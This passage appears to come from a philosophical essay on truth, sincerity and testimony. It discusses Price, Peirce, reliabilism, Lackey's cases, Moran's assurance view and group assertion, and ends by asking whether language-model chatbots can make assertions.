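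Knowles thinks that Bacon and Macarthur rely on this later version of Rorty. If everyone who forms a belief is trying to get something right, it is easy to explain why people find fault with those who contradict them, and Price has little left to object to. Bacon and Macarthur still need to explain why disagreements about ice cream are different. Price's correction applies instead to the earlier Rorty, who reduced justification to practical usefulness. Rorty commented on Price's paper several years after making the concession, but Knowles thinks he was still arguing mostly as he had before it.

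Only Rorty's earlier view seems to give the honest speaker and the successful conformist equal standing. The later Rorty could say that the conformist who follows the manual is wrong about the bridge, whatever her colleagues think.

### Caring what others think

Price's norm works through approval and disapproval, and he accepts that it affects only speakers who care what others think of them. A speaker indifferent to praise and blame might understand that others considered her mistaken, but their disapproval would give her no reason to argue.

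This raises a problem, because people who want approval can often get it more easily by giving in. Suppose two engineers disagree about a bridge. If one of them lets the disagreement stand, she loses 3 units of her colleagues' good opinion. Arguing it out takes effort worth 1 unit to her, so she would sooner argue than do nothing. But she can also just say that she has changed her mind. This costs her nothing unless her colleagues discover that she doesn't mean it, in which case she loses 10 units. If the probability of discovery is *p*, she does better to argue only when

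10*p* > 1

or when the chance of discovery is more than 10 per cent. (The numbers are invented, but any similar ones would raise the same problem.)

So the truth norm by itself pushes speakers towards agreement, and they could respond by pretending to agree. Price's other norms have to rule that out. An engineer who pretends to change her mind is insincere, and one who changes it merely to be agreeable lacks adequate grounds. If a community punished disagreement more reliably than insincerity, its members would learn to conform.

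Even with all three norms in force, a speaker may sincerely come to share the majority's mistake. Some of Solomon Asch's subjects, for example, decided that the group must be right about the lines. People can censure only what they believe is false, so a mistaken majority will disapprove of the one person who is right.

### Does approval make claims true?

None of this makes truth a product of approval. Under the norm, it is incorrect to call a bridge safe if it isn't, and whether it is safe depends on the cables. Approval helps explain why people comply with the norm. Similarly, drivers may keep to a speed limit only because they fear fines, but whether they are within the limit depends on how fast they are driving.

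The comparison isn't perfect, since the authorities had a limit in mind before they set the fines. On Price's account, the practice of approving and disapproving comes first, and speakers have a norm of truth because of it. Price develops this idea from Davidson's account of how creatures could acquire the notion of a mistake. In one of Davidson's examples, two lionesses respond similarly to a gazelle. If one animal later reacts as if to a familiar danger, the other doesn't, and no danger appears, an observer can say that the first made a mistake. Davidson thought this leaves room for the animals to acquire the idea of error, but that we probably can't tell "how that room gets filled".

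Price thinks we can say something about how creatures came to have a standard of truth. Our ancestors had to start treating disagreement as a sign that somebody was at fault, and praising or criticising one another accordingly. Social animals already used praise and blame, so our ancestors only had to put them to a new use. This account doesn't define truth as what the group praised. If everyone had praised an animal for fleeing from nothing, there would still have been no danger.

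Williams declined to offer a genealogy of truth itself, partly because Davidson had argued that truth is too basic to define. Price replies that a genealogy doesn't need a definition. Davidson's list of basic concepts also includes knowledge, yet Williams accepted Edward Craig's genealogy of knowledge.

### Would the norm survive its explanation?

People who learned that they argue only because they dislike disagreement might lose interest in arguing. Price calls this possibility dialogical nihilism and doubts it is a real danger. People go on wanting food and sex after learning where these desires come from, and he expects them to go on caring about truth too. He adds that if the explanation did undermine the practice, that would be a reason to keep it quiet but would not show it was false.

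Knowles is less confident, and builds on an objection by Paul Showler. Someone who already suspects that moral and political disputes have no right answer might give them up after learning that only a natural tendency keeps them going. Price himself allows that people leave disagreements about taste unresolved, so the tendency can be resisted.

Knowles thinks the solution depends on what the norm is for, and that each of two possible answers creates a problem for Price. One is that the norm helps people influence one another. Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier have argued that the primary function of argument is to persuade others. But people ordinarily distinguish convincing someone with reasons from getting their way by other means, such as threats, and Knowles doubts that their faith in argument would survive the discovery that it had evolved for the latter. The other possible answer is that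 the norm helps people keep track of their surroundings. People could then endorse it fully knowing its origin, but claims about the natural world would seem to have a privilege that claims about value or beauty lack. Price wants to avoid this division because he holds that no part of language has the special job of representing reality.

The second answer creates some difficulty for Price's theory of language, but not for the idea that truth differs from acceptance. A reader who doesn't share his wider theory can accept that people correct one another about rivers and bridges because those who do so are less likely to drown. This explanation fits moral argument less easily, as Knowles says, but it works well for the cases in which a conformist can do the most obvious damage.

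### What would survive further inquiry

Peirce offers pragmatists a different way to separate truth from what people currently accept. As Misak presents his view, a true belief would be "indefeasible", meaning that neither experience nor argument would overturn it, however much further people investigated and debated. Inquiry must also be answerable to experience, so it isn't enough for a belief to satisfy the people who hold it. Misak contrasts Peirce with James, who tended to say that truth is what works or satisfies here and now.

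Misak and Albert Atkin both draw on Peirce for the view that a speaker who asserts a claim commits herself to its surviving further inquiry. She can't fulfil this commitment by pleasing the chair, or even every engineer alive. If a government banned all further tests of the bridge and everyone came to believe it was safe, the belief would have survived only because inquiry had stopped.

Misak also finds the difference between being unjustified and being wrong in the work of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In an example from 1929, a man refuses a cake because he thinks it would make him ill, but other people know it is harmless. If he has the same information and still refuses, they may call him irrational. If he has no way of knowing, they can still call him mistaken, and may argue the point with facts he could not have known. This is very close to Price's distinction between the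 norms of personal warrant and truth, and Price recommends Ramsey to Rorty, Williams and Davidson.

Peirce's view faces two standard worries. The first concerns facts that have left no trace. Either a worker was whistling when he crossed the bridge on its opening day or he wasn't, but perhaps no amount of inquiry could now settle which. Peirceans often reply that inquirers need only hope that their question has an answer they can find. This makes sense of how people inquire, but leaves open what makes it true that the man was whistling. The second worry is about which inquiries count. A committee of flatterers could investigate forever without overturning anything the chair believed. Peirce excludes such a committee by requiring that inquiry answer to experience. This requirement has more substance than Rorty's appeal to better audiences, because the bridge may fall down whatever the committee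 concludes.

Price thinks speakers can hold one another to a norm of truth without any idea of where inquiry would end. They need only treat disagreement as a fault. This plausibly describes everyday talk, but Peirce's view better explains why disagreements are worth arguing about, which Knowles finds missing from Price's account. Misak also denies that Peirce's view confines truth to the physical world. She thinks there is one concept of truth and many ways of finding out what is true, so beliefs about causes, numbers and right and wrong can all aim at it. If she is right, people's opinions could be answerable to something beyond themselves without the division that Price wants to avoid. This depends on showing what moral opinions answer to, which is much harder than doing the same for an opinion about a bridge.

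### A norm without a property

Lynch, in *The Price of Truth*, agrees with Price that understanding truth means understanding what it does, and that one thing it does is serve as a norm. He disagrees with the further idea that truth, as a property of beliefs, is something like a "metaphysical myth".

Lynch distinguishes two claims that people make when they say truth is a value. The first is that a belief is correct when it is true, and the second is that true beliefs are good to have, so inquirers should pursue them. Someone could accept the first and question the second, just as a player may know that a move is correct because it wins and still wonder why anyone should care about winning. The distinction exposes a weakness in Rorty's argument, which concerns goals. Even if people can pursue truth only by seeking justification, truth could still be what makes a belief correct. Lynch thinks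 this standard of correctness also explains why justification matters, since beliefs based on evidence are likely to be true.

A deflationist might reply that the norm tells us nothing about truth. It only sums up a long list of smaller norms, such as these:

- It is correct to believe that snow is white if and only if snow is white.
- It is correct to believe that the bridge is safe if and only if the bridge is safe.

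Neither item mentions truth, and the word "true" just saves people from reciting the whole list. Lynch answers that this gets the justification backwards. A person should keep her promises to Tom and to Bridget because people should keep their promises. Likewise, she should accept each item on the list because it is correct to believe what is true. The general principle supports the particular norms, so we do learn something about truth from it.

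This is a strong argument against deflationists who think "true" is only a convenient abbreviation. It is less clearly effective against Price, who already insists that truth also serves as a norm. He can accept the general principle and explain why people hold it by describing how they treat disagreement. To refute him, Lynch would have to show that this explanation also needs a property of truth.

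We don't seem to need a property of truth to explain particular failures. If everyone accepted the engineer's verdict that the bridge was safe and it then fell, we can explain what went wrong by saying that the cables had corroded. A property of truth looks more useful for explaining why communities that argue tend to do better across thousands of subjects, since it is natural to say that more of their beliefs are true. But a deflationist can say this too, using "true" to talk about beliefs on bridges, rivers and buses in one sentence. On either view, the engineer's verdict was false even though everybody had accepted it.

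## Can speech be reliable without being sincere?

Someone about to drive over the bridge needs the engineer's verdict to be true. She may not care what he privately believes, or whether he spoke out of honesty, duty or fear, as long as verdicts like his are mostly right. Reliabilism, a family of theories about knowledge, supports this attitude. In the simplest version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a person knows something if she believes it, it is true, and her belief comes from a reliable process. A process is reliable if it yields mostly true beliefs, as good eyesight in daylight does and guessing does not.

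The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes what leads a speaker to say something from what leads a hearer to accept it. An example by Sanford Goldberg shows why the speaker's part matters when someone learns from testimony. Wilma has long known Fred to be truthful, and she believes him when he tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In one version, Fred knows where Barney was. In another, Fred has for once made up a story, and it happens to be true. Wilma does the same thing in both versions, but she seems to know where Barney was only in the first.

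In the second version Fred is both insincere and unreliable, so the example doesn't show which of these faults keeps Wilma from knowing. To find out, philosophers have looked for speakers with only one of them.

### Knowing speakers who don't pass on knowledge

A father visits his mother in hospital and tells her that her grandson is fine. The boy has serious health problems, but he is well today, and his father knows it. If the boy had been ill, or even dead, his father would have said the same thing to avoid upsetting her. Graham (2016), in *Testimonial Knowledge*, adapts this case from Robert Nozick and concludes that the grandmother does not come to know that the boy is well. The father is sincere by Searle's criterion because he believes what he says. He has the same fault as the pleaser, who knows that the bridge is safe but would have told the chair so even if it were not.

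Graham explains the failure with the idea of a safe basis. A belief has a safe basis if a person who formed beliefs in that way would not easily be mistaken. The test applies to the way of forming beliefs, not just to the particular belief. Someone who accepts that 14 + 27 = 41 because a coin landed heads believes something that could not have been false, but the coin could easily have led him to a wrong answer. The grandmother's belief is true, but she could easily have heard the same comforting words when they were false.

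How easily speech can be reliable without being sincere depends partly on how often the acceptable answer is true. If the boy were hardly ever ill, his grandmother would seldom go wrong by trusting his father. Similarly, if nearly all the company's bridges are sound, nearly all the pleaser's verdicts are true. Those verdicts are reliable in the simple sense, but a sign on the wall that says "safe" would also be reliable in that sense.

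### The consistent liar and the creationist teacher

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes two cases in which the speaker disbelieves what she says, yet her hearers seem to learn from her.

Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her lie consistently about wild animals, so that she reports deer as horses and horses as deer. A surgeon can't safely remove the lesion, so he secretly creates a second one that disrupts the connection between what she perceives and what she believes.

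- Before the operation, Bertha sees a deer, believes it is a deer and says that it was a horse.
- After the operation, she sees a deer, believes it is a horse and says that it was a deer.

The false belief and the lie cancel out because each reverses the other. If the second lesion had made Bertha mistake deer for cows, she would have had to lie by saying "deer" whenever she thought she saw a cow. Bertha tells Henry, who knows nothing about either lesion, that there is a deer near the trail. Although she says the opposite of what she believes every time, Lackey and Graham both think that Henry comes to know this, because what she says about animals is now almost always true and he would not easily be misled.

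Lackey's other speaker is Stella, a devout Christian who teaches ten-year-olds. She believes in creationism as a matter of faith but recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against it. She thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports, so she tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey calls this a selfless assertion. The speaker says something because she has good evidence for it but, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, doesn't believe it.

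It is hard to deny that Stella's pupils learn some biology, but she may only be passing on what the scientists who wrote her textbooks know. Graham describes a variation that rules out this explanation. Another creationist teacher has studied fossils so carefully that she is nearly an expert. On a field trip, she finds a fossil which proves that ancient humans once lived in the area. She tells her pupils that they did, though she doesn't believe it. Nobody knew this before, so she can't be passing on a scientist's knowledge.

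Stella is a better model of real speakers than Bertha because she makes sure that her words follow the evidence, whereas Bertha is accurate only by an accident of surgery.

### Do the hearers learn by taking the speaker's word?

Robert Audi and Elizabeth Fricker, among others, reply that Henry and the pupils acquire knowledge but not *testimonial* knowledge. A person can learn from someone's words without taking her word for anything. If a woman sings, in a soprano voice, that she has a soprano voice, James may believe it because he recognises the sound of a soprano. On this reply, Henry and the pupils likewise treat the speaker's words as a sign, and rely on what they already know about how such signs correlate with the facts.

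Graham answers that Henry and the pupils have no such knowledge. James relies on his own ear, but Henry treats Bertha as he would anyone else who told him about a deer, and the pupils treat their teacher as they would one who believed the lesson. Graham seems right about the cases as described. If Bertha told the surgeon about a deer, he would be in a position more like James's, because he knows about both lesions.

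Zimmerman (2008), in a review of Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, accepts that hearers can learn from Stella but doubts that what she says matters more than what she believes. If her pupils discovered that she rejected what she taught them, some would want to know why, and might come to share her reasons. So their assumptions about her beliefs seem to have supported what they learned. Zimmerman adds that liars, flatterers and schemers vastly outnumber selfless asserters, so a listener who finds out that a speaker doesn't believe her own words is usually right to stop trusting them.

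A reliabilist can agree with all of this. It makes sincerity a good sign of reliability, but insincere speech can occasionally be reliable too, just as food from a dirty kitchen can occasionally be safe.

### Tebben's defence of the knowledge rule

Stella's case also challenges the rule that one must assert only what one knows. Knowledge normally requires belief, so she breaks the rule, yet most philosophers who discuss her think she speaks properly. John Turri gave similar stories to participants in experiments, and most said that the teacher believed and knew what she taught, even when the story stated that she didn't believe it. Tebben, in *Selfless Assertions and the Knowledge Norm*, objects that people who reject part of the story aren't judging Lackey's case.

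Ivan Milić offers another defence, arguing that Stella asserts only the weaker claim that, according to the best available evidence, humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, which she does believe. Tebben replies with a case outside the classroom, in which Stella thinks it irrational to base her beliefs on faith, wishes she could stop, and tells her own children about evolution because she wants them to know the truth. One of them objects that she doesn't even believe it. To answer, she has to say that evidence, not faith, shows what is true in such matters, and she is then defending evolution itself rather than just a summary of the evidence.

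In Tebben's other example, Bruno's depression makes him believe that his life will be full of frustration and sorrow. He knows that the illness causes this belief, and he can see that he has a loving family and a stable job. He tells his wife that a happy future lies ahead of him, in an earnest effort to tell her the truth. By Searle's criterion he is still insincere, because he doesn't believe what he says.

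Tebben's own solution is that knowledge requires commitment instead of belief. Someone committed to a proposition is obliged to reason and act as though it were true, and she properly takes on this obligation only if she has some indication that it is true. Tebben supports this solution by considering eliminative materialism, the theory that there are no psychological states and so no beliefs. The theory might be correct, and if it were, scientists could discover this. They would then know something without believing anything. People commit themselves to a proposition by asserting it, so Stella becomes committed to evolution as she asserts it. She already has good evidence for it, so on Tebben's view she knows it and obeys the rule.

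The argument from eliminative materialism is not persuasive by itself. Someone who thinks knowledge requires belief will say that without beliefs there would be no knowledge, so nobody could know that the theory was correct. Even if Tebben is right about Stella, his solution doesn't extend to Bertha. She commits herself to there having been a deer, but as far as she can tell it was a horse, so Henry still learns from a speaker who doesn't know what she tells him.

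### Which process has to be reliable?

On his first visit to Chicago, Pierre asks the nearest passer-by, Zoe, the way to the Sears Tower. Zoe knows the way and would not give directions unless they were right. But everyone else in that part of the city is incompetent or a liar, and Pierre might just as easily have asked one of them. Lackey and Graham hold that he doesn't know where the tower is, although Zoe's assertion was reliable. Graham concludes that the hearer's whole method has to be safe for the hearer to gain knowledge, and Pierre's method of asking whoever was closest was not safe.

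This verdict depends on how one describes the method, since "asking a passer-by" is unreliable there but "asking Zoe" is reliable. Reliabilists call this the generality problem, and Zimmerman raises it with a case from Lackey's book. Helen, who is normally trustworthy, mistakenly recommends Lucy as an expert on birds, and a listener believes what Lucy tells him about albatrosses. He is using both an unreliable process, trusting Lucy about birds, and a reliable one, trusting the experts whom Helen recommends. A natural answer is to choose the description that matches what the hearer is responding to. This works for Pierre, who knows nothing about Zoe except that she is near, but it helps less when a hearer responds to several things at once.

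In *Unreliable Testimony*, Fricker says the leading objection to reliabilism is that it neglects whether a person forms her beliefs rationally and responsibly. Suppose two strangers tell a driver about the traffic on two different roads. One stranger is reliable and the other isn't, but the driver can't tell which is which. If justification depends on the speaker's reliability, she is justified in believing only the reliable stranger, even though she has equally good reasons for believing both. A reliabilist can reply that both beliefs are reasonable but only one is knowledge. The driver has done nothing wrong in believing either stranger, but she would be better off taking the road the reliable one told her about.

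### What assertion is for

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig, whose method Williams adapted, traces the concept of knowledge to the need to pick out a speaker like Zoe from the people around her. On his account, a good informant on some question is likely enough to be right about it, willing to share the answer, and recognisable as someone likely to be right. Her reasons for sharing it don't matter unless they make her a worse informant. Zoe meets the first two conditions, but Pierre could not have recognised that she was likely to be right.

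In a similar theory of assertion, Graham defines a thing's function as a beneficial effect that helps explain why it persists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but pumping is their function because it helps explain why animals still have hearts. Assertion persists because speakers gain from influencing what others believe and hearers gain from true information. If speakers rarely provided true information, hearers would stop listening and speakers would lose their influence. Passing on true information is therefore a function of assertion, even though a particular speaker may care only about her influence.

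Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion hold in *Sharing Knowledge* (2021) that assertion's function is to produce knowledge in hearers, not just true belief. They infer that a good assertion is one disposed to do this. Stella's assertion plausibly meets their standard. The pleaser's verdict doesn't, since she would have given it whatever the state of the bridge. So they can find a fault in the pleaser's assertion that the usual rules don't cover.

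One might object that pleasing people may also be a function of assertion, since people keep making assertions partly because listeners enjoy them. Guests, for example, have praised their hosts' cooking for centuries, often regardless of the food, and hosts enjoy it. Defenders of these accounts can reply that a compliment normally pleases the cook because he takes it as a sign that the food was good. If everyone knew that guests praised every meal in the same words, the praise would no longer flatter anyone.

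### An accurate speaker who adds nothing

A speaker can be as accurate as anyone could reasonably ask and still tell a particular hearer nothing. Suppose a chief engineer judges whether bridges are safe. She is right 90 per cent of the time and knows it, so when she thinks a bridge is safe she is 90 per cent confident. Her assistant finds out what she thinks and says the same. He is therefore also right 90 per cent of the time. But he would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, so his agreement leaves the probability that the bridge is safe at

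(0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.9

A colleague examines the same bridges without knowing her opinion and sincerely says what he thinks. He is right only 70 per cent of the time, but his mistakes are independent of hers, so he is no more likely to be wrong about the bridges she gets wrong than about the others. The table shows what happens with 100 bridges that she thinks are safe, 90 of which are.

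| What she hears | Safe bridges | Unsafe bridges | Her confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant agrees | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| The colleague agrees | 63 | 3 | 63/66, or about 95% |
| The colleague disagrees | 27 | 7 | 27/34, or about 79% |

Even when the colleague disagrees, she should think the bridge is probably safe. But suppose she opens a bridge only if she is at least 85 per cent confident. If she consults the assistant, she will open all 100, including the ten unsafe ones. If she consults the colleague instead, she will hold back 34 for another inspection, including seven of the ten unsafe ones. She therefore does better to consult the colleague, even though he is wrong three times as often as the assistant.

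The number of speakers matters only if they are independent. If three such colleagues disagreed with her, her confidence should fall to about 41 per cent, whereas 300 assistants would leave it unchanged. Alvin Goldman made a related point in 2001 about a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion gets no further evidence from counting the disciples.

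A visitor who knows nothing about the bridge, and thinks it as likely to be unsafe as safe, can still become 90 per cent confident by asking the assistant. The chief engineer learns nothing from the same answer, because it came from her own opinion.

The colleague's sincerity doesn't affect the calculation. A colleague like Bertha, whose lies and false beliefs cancelled out often enough to make him right 70 per cent of the time, would be just as useful. The assistant could also be sincere and still add nothing. If he had concluded that his chief must be right, as some of Asch's subjects did about the group, he would believe every verdict he gave. But a speaker who wants to please has to fit her words to what the hearer thinks, so she can't give an independent opinion, whereas a sincere speaker might.

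Reliabilists can take account of this by asking a more specific question than how often a speaker is right. The chief engineer needs to know how often a speaker would call an unsafe bridge safe after she had judged it safe. The assistant would always do so, and the colleague would do so 30 per cent of the time.

### Brandom's parrot

Robert Brandom, who treats assertion as a commitment that speakers must defend, doubts that reliability is enough, even when it is independent of other people's opinions. He imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red. It may be as accurate as a person with normal eyesight, and it isn't echoing anyone. But it doesn't understand that red things are coloured, or that something red all over can't also be green all over. A person who calls a thing red accepts such consequences and can give or ask for reasons. Brandom thinks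 the parrot has no concept of red and makes no claim.

Reliabilists can grant this without giving up much. Reliabilism is a theory of which true beliefs count as knowledge, so if the parrot has no beliefs about colour, it isn't a case of reliable belief without knowledge. Somebody in the next room who knows about the parrot's training can still learn from the squawk that something red is there, as she could learn the temperature from a thermometer. Craig distinguishes informants, who tell people things, from mere sources of information, such as tree rings, and the parrot is a mere source.

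They can also explain part of the value of understanding. Suppose a red lamp makes white paper look red. The parrot squawks at the paper, but a person who understands what "red" means and knows what coloured light does can work out that the paper may be white. Her understanding makes her reliable in more situations.

This reply explains why hearers would usually prefer an informant who understands what she says, but it does not refute Brandom's main point. However well the trainer prepared the parrot for lamps, it still could not say what follows from its words, so on any commitment account it would not be asserting anything. Reliability may be all a hearer needs to learn from a sound, but it is not enough to make the sound an assertion.

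### Moran's assurance view

Richard Moran thinks that treating speakers as instruments leaves out what people do when they tell each other things. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, he argues that telling someone something gives them a reason to believe it that differs in kind from ordinary evidence. The speaker freely takes responsibility for its truth and so gives the hearer an assurance. Graham (2020) explains in *Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words* that, on this view, the speaker also gives the hearer a right to complain if she can't support what she has said. Believing the speaker, and not just believing that what she said is true, means accepting her assurance.

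Moran supports his view with an argument about planted evidence. A detective who learns that someone left a footprint deliberately to make him believe something will stop trusting it. Speakers always choose their words deliberately too, often to make the hearer believe something, but hearers don't normally distrust them for that reason. Moran concludes that hearers can't be treating words merely as evidence.

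Graham replies that it depends on why someone left the footprint. The detective imagines a criminal who wants to frame an innocent person. But a hiker might leave clear footprints so that her friends can follow her, and they would be right to rely on the footprints even though she made them on purpose. Similarly, a hearer can treat a speaker's assertion as evidence produced for the hearer's benefit.

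Moran also compares assurance with promising. A promise to weed the garden gives the other person a reason to count on it, and an assurance that it rained in Portland is similarly supposed to give her a reason to believe it. Schmitt, in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, points out several differences. A half-hearted promise binds the speaker as firmly as an emphatic one, but a half-hearted assurance gives less reason for belief. Someone who carelessly promises to weed the garden still has to weed it, but someone who carelessly assures a listener that it rained hasn't given him a good reason to think that it did. Moran accepts that an assurance provides a good reason only if further conditions hold, such as that the speaker is sincere and has taken proper care. To a reliabilist, those conditions seem to be what gives the listener a reason to believe.

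Lackey presses the same point with an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice-cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing her. She knows as much about your friend as you do and is just as good at judging what people say. Only you received an assurance, but her belief seems no less justified than yours. This is a serious problem for philosophers such as Edward Hinchman and Benjamin McMyler, who think that the special reason belongs only to the person addressed.

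Graham instead reads Moran as saying that only you can complain if the shop turns out to be shut, but that anyone who knows you could complain has the same reason to think your friend was careful. Similarly, only the police can enforce a speed limit, but other drivers can also count on people not to exceed it by much. This accounts for Evelyn's case, but it brings Moran's view much closer to his opponents'. If an assurance gives people a reason to believe it because the prospect of complaint makes speakers careful, it works by making their statements more reliable.

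Small children are a further difficulty. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, in Hinchman's version the hearer must recognise that the speaker intends to give her a reason by getting her to recognise that very intention. Children usually can't follow such layers of intention until they are about five or six, but they learn from what their parents tell them long before that.

These replies show that people can learn from speech without assurance, but not that assurance is unimportant. A man who misses his train because of a slow clock may be annoyed, but the clock hasn't let him down the way a friend would have by telling him the wrong time. A reliabilist can accept that the friend would owe him an apology, and deny only that this obligation would have given him a reason to believe the friend.

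The assurance view also distinguishes Stella from Bertha, even though they are equally reliable. Moran recognises two ways of being sincere in giving an assurance: believing what one says and having the reasons one claims to have. Stella lacks the belief but has the reasons, and she can explain the evidence for evolution if a pupil challenges her. Bertha has neither. If Henry asks why he should think there was a deer, she has no honest answer, because everything she believes about the animal suggests it was a horse.

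A reliabilist would explain the difference by what each speaker would say if circumstances changed. Stella follows the evidence, so if biologists revised their account of human origins, she would revise her lesson. Bertha's statements about deer are true only as long as her two lesions match. If a doctor cured either one, she would start telling Henry about horses whenever she saw a deer.

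## Can a speaker without ordinary motives assert anything?

Bertha and Stella both say things they don't believe, but they are people, and people ordinarily have motives to stay fairly close to the truth. A speaker may want to inform her hearers, to be believed, to protect her reputation, or to avoid blame for being wrong. Loudspeakers, companies and language models have none of these motives, or have them only in an extended sense, yet people learn things from all three.

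Accounts of assertion differ in which of these motives they require.

| Account | What an asserter needs | Motive required |
|---|---|---|
| Norms (Williamson) | A rule of assertion applies to her | None |
| Effects (Stalnaker) | She proposes a change to what the participants take for granted | Wanting hearers to accept the claim |
| Causes (Frege, on the causal reading) | She has a belief and speaks in order to pass it on | Wanting to inform |
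| Causes, more loosely (Bach and Harnish) | She intends her words as a reason to think she has the belief | Wanting to seem to believe it |
| Commitment as liability (Peirce) | She is open to penalties if the claim is false | None, though penalties deter only those who mind them |
| Commitment as a duty to give reasons (Brandom) | She must answer legitimate challenges | None, though she must be able to give reasons |

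Only the causal reading of Frege requires the speaker to want to pass on what she believes, so it has trouble with liars. The normative and commitment accounts require no motive, but they have to explain how rules and responsibilities come to apply to a speaker. Shapiro (2018), in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, finds Brandom's commitment account more defensible than Peirce's. The choice between them matters for unusual speakers, because a machine that nobody can penalise might still be able to defend what it says.

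### The station loudspeaker

A loudspeaker at a station announces, "The train to York will leave from platform 4." An actor recorded the words years ago, and a computer assembled them from the timetable, so nobody chose to say this sentence, and perhaps nobody at the railway believed it. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller discuss a similar airport announcement in a passage quoted in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025). They ask why it should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does, since the message has the same function and passengers learn from it in the same way.

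One answer is that the railway makes the assertion in both cases. If the train leaves from platform 7, passengers will complain to the railway, and an employee who had read the announcement from a screen could fairly say that he was only passing it on. The railway installed the system so that passengers would rely on it. So the ordinary motives are present, but they belong to the people who run the railway.

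### Speaking through someone else

Philosophers call it proxy assertion when a principal asserts something through a proxy, who speaks on the principal's behalf. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* gives an example from March 2017, when Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, said that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. Lewis spoke the words, but a reporter wrote that Obama had asserted this through him.

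A spokesperson needn't believe the statement she reads. Suppose a company's directors have good grounds for thinking their bridge is safe, and their press officer announces this while privately doubting it. The company's statement is sincere, because the relevant beliefs are the directors', not hers. Now suppose the directors know the cables have corroded, and they tell a trusting press officer to announce that the bridge is safe. The company is lying even though she believes the statement.

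A company can also assert something that none of its employees believes. One director expects the bridge to open in April and the other expects June. They settle on May, and the press officer, who has no opinion, announces, "The bridge will open in May." The directors have only agreed on wording, and the press officer isn't speaking for herself, so no individual seems to have asserted this. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Group Assertion* that a group can assert a proposition even when no individual does, and that the typical features of assertion then apply only to the group. For example, the company has to explain itself if the bridge is still shut in June.

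Lackey distinguishes two kinds of group assertion. In the coordinated kind, members produce a statement together, as when a research team composes a sentence. In the more common kind, someone with the proper authority speaks for the group, as the chair of a philosophy department might. The philosopher Leo Townsend, who agrees that such assertions belong to the group, says Lackey also requires the spokesperson to have the right intentions and to speak in virtue of her authority. For example, a chair's casual complaint about the weather does not commit the department to anything.

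Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account can't distinguish what a group asserts from what it merely implies, or lying from misleading. Garibay Garcia, in *Authority and group assertion*, argues that the division into coordinated and spokesperson cases leaves out some group assertions. Tollefsen (2019), in *Can Groups Assert That P?*, notes that whether groups can assert anything depends partly on what sort of act assertion is. For example, the announcement about May is easily an assertion on a commitment account, since the public can hold the company to the date, but on the causal reading of Frege the company would need a belief that it doesn't seem to have.

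A company can't fear blame, but it can lose customers and pay damages, and its directors usually want to avoid both. So people with ordinary motives answer for what the public hears from the loudspeaker and the press officer. It is less clear that anyone does so for a language model's output.

### Butlin and Viebahn's two requirements

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of writing to predict how passages continue. They then usually fine-tune it, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on fine-tuned models.

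Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that something can make assertions only if it meets two requirements. Its outputs must have descriptive functions, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms.

A model that has had only the first stage of training fails the first requirement. Its outputs are supposed to be likely continuations, so if someone gives it the start of an essay full of mistakes, it is working properly if it adds more mistakes. Butlin and Viebahn accept that a model fine-tuned for correctness, or for staying close to reliable sources, may meet the first requirement, but they think it fails the second.

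Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on sanctions:

- Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
- The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Some chatbots may also meet the second condition, since human judgements of their answers shape what they say later. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer to show that these two conditions aren't enough. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to complaints, but it doesn't seem to assert that the room is at 20 degrees, and nobody could punish it for being wrong. It lacks any interest in being right. Butlin and Viebahn think that having interests would probably require being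 conscious or caring about something, and they see little reason to think that current chatbots do either.

### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne think that flatly denying that chatbots make assertions fails to explain why they seem so much like asserters. People keep using chatbots partly because their answers are informative often enough. Chatbots also appear to switch between speech acts. A false sentence worries users if the chatbot presents it as fact, but not if it occurs in a story they asked for. When a user challenges a claim, a chatbot will usually defend it, explain it or take it back.

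There are also serious objections to the view that chatbots can assert things. Chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, and may be unable to reason about what their hearers think. Bernard Williams raised a version of the second objection in 1973. He thought a machine could make assertions only in an impoverished sense, because asserting involves deciding whether to say what one believes. Butlin and Viebahn's objection about sanctions is a fourth. Williams and Bayne call the result a dilemma, because neither accepting nor rejecting chatbot assertion adequately accounts for the considerations on both sides.

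One answer is to treat chatbots as proxies that speak on someone else's behalf. Philip Nickel, who first proposed this, compared a machine's speech to that of an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but her father is responsible for the request. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no one in the father's position, because no person chose or endorsed its answer. There are special cases, such as a police department that lets a system issue traffic fines and may endorse everything the system produces.

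They take a second objection from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only read out a script, so they are conduits for someone else's assertion. Others have to work out what the principal would say, so they make their own assertions about what the principal thinks. If chatbots are conduits, the proxy view ignores how much they contribute. If they are the second kind of proxy, all the original objections apply again.

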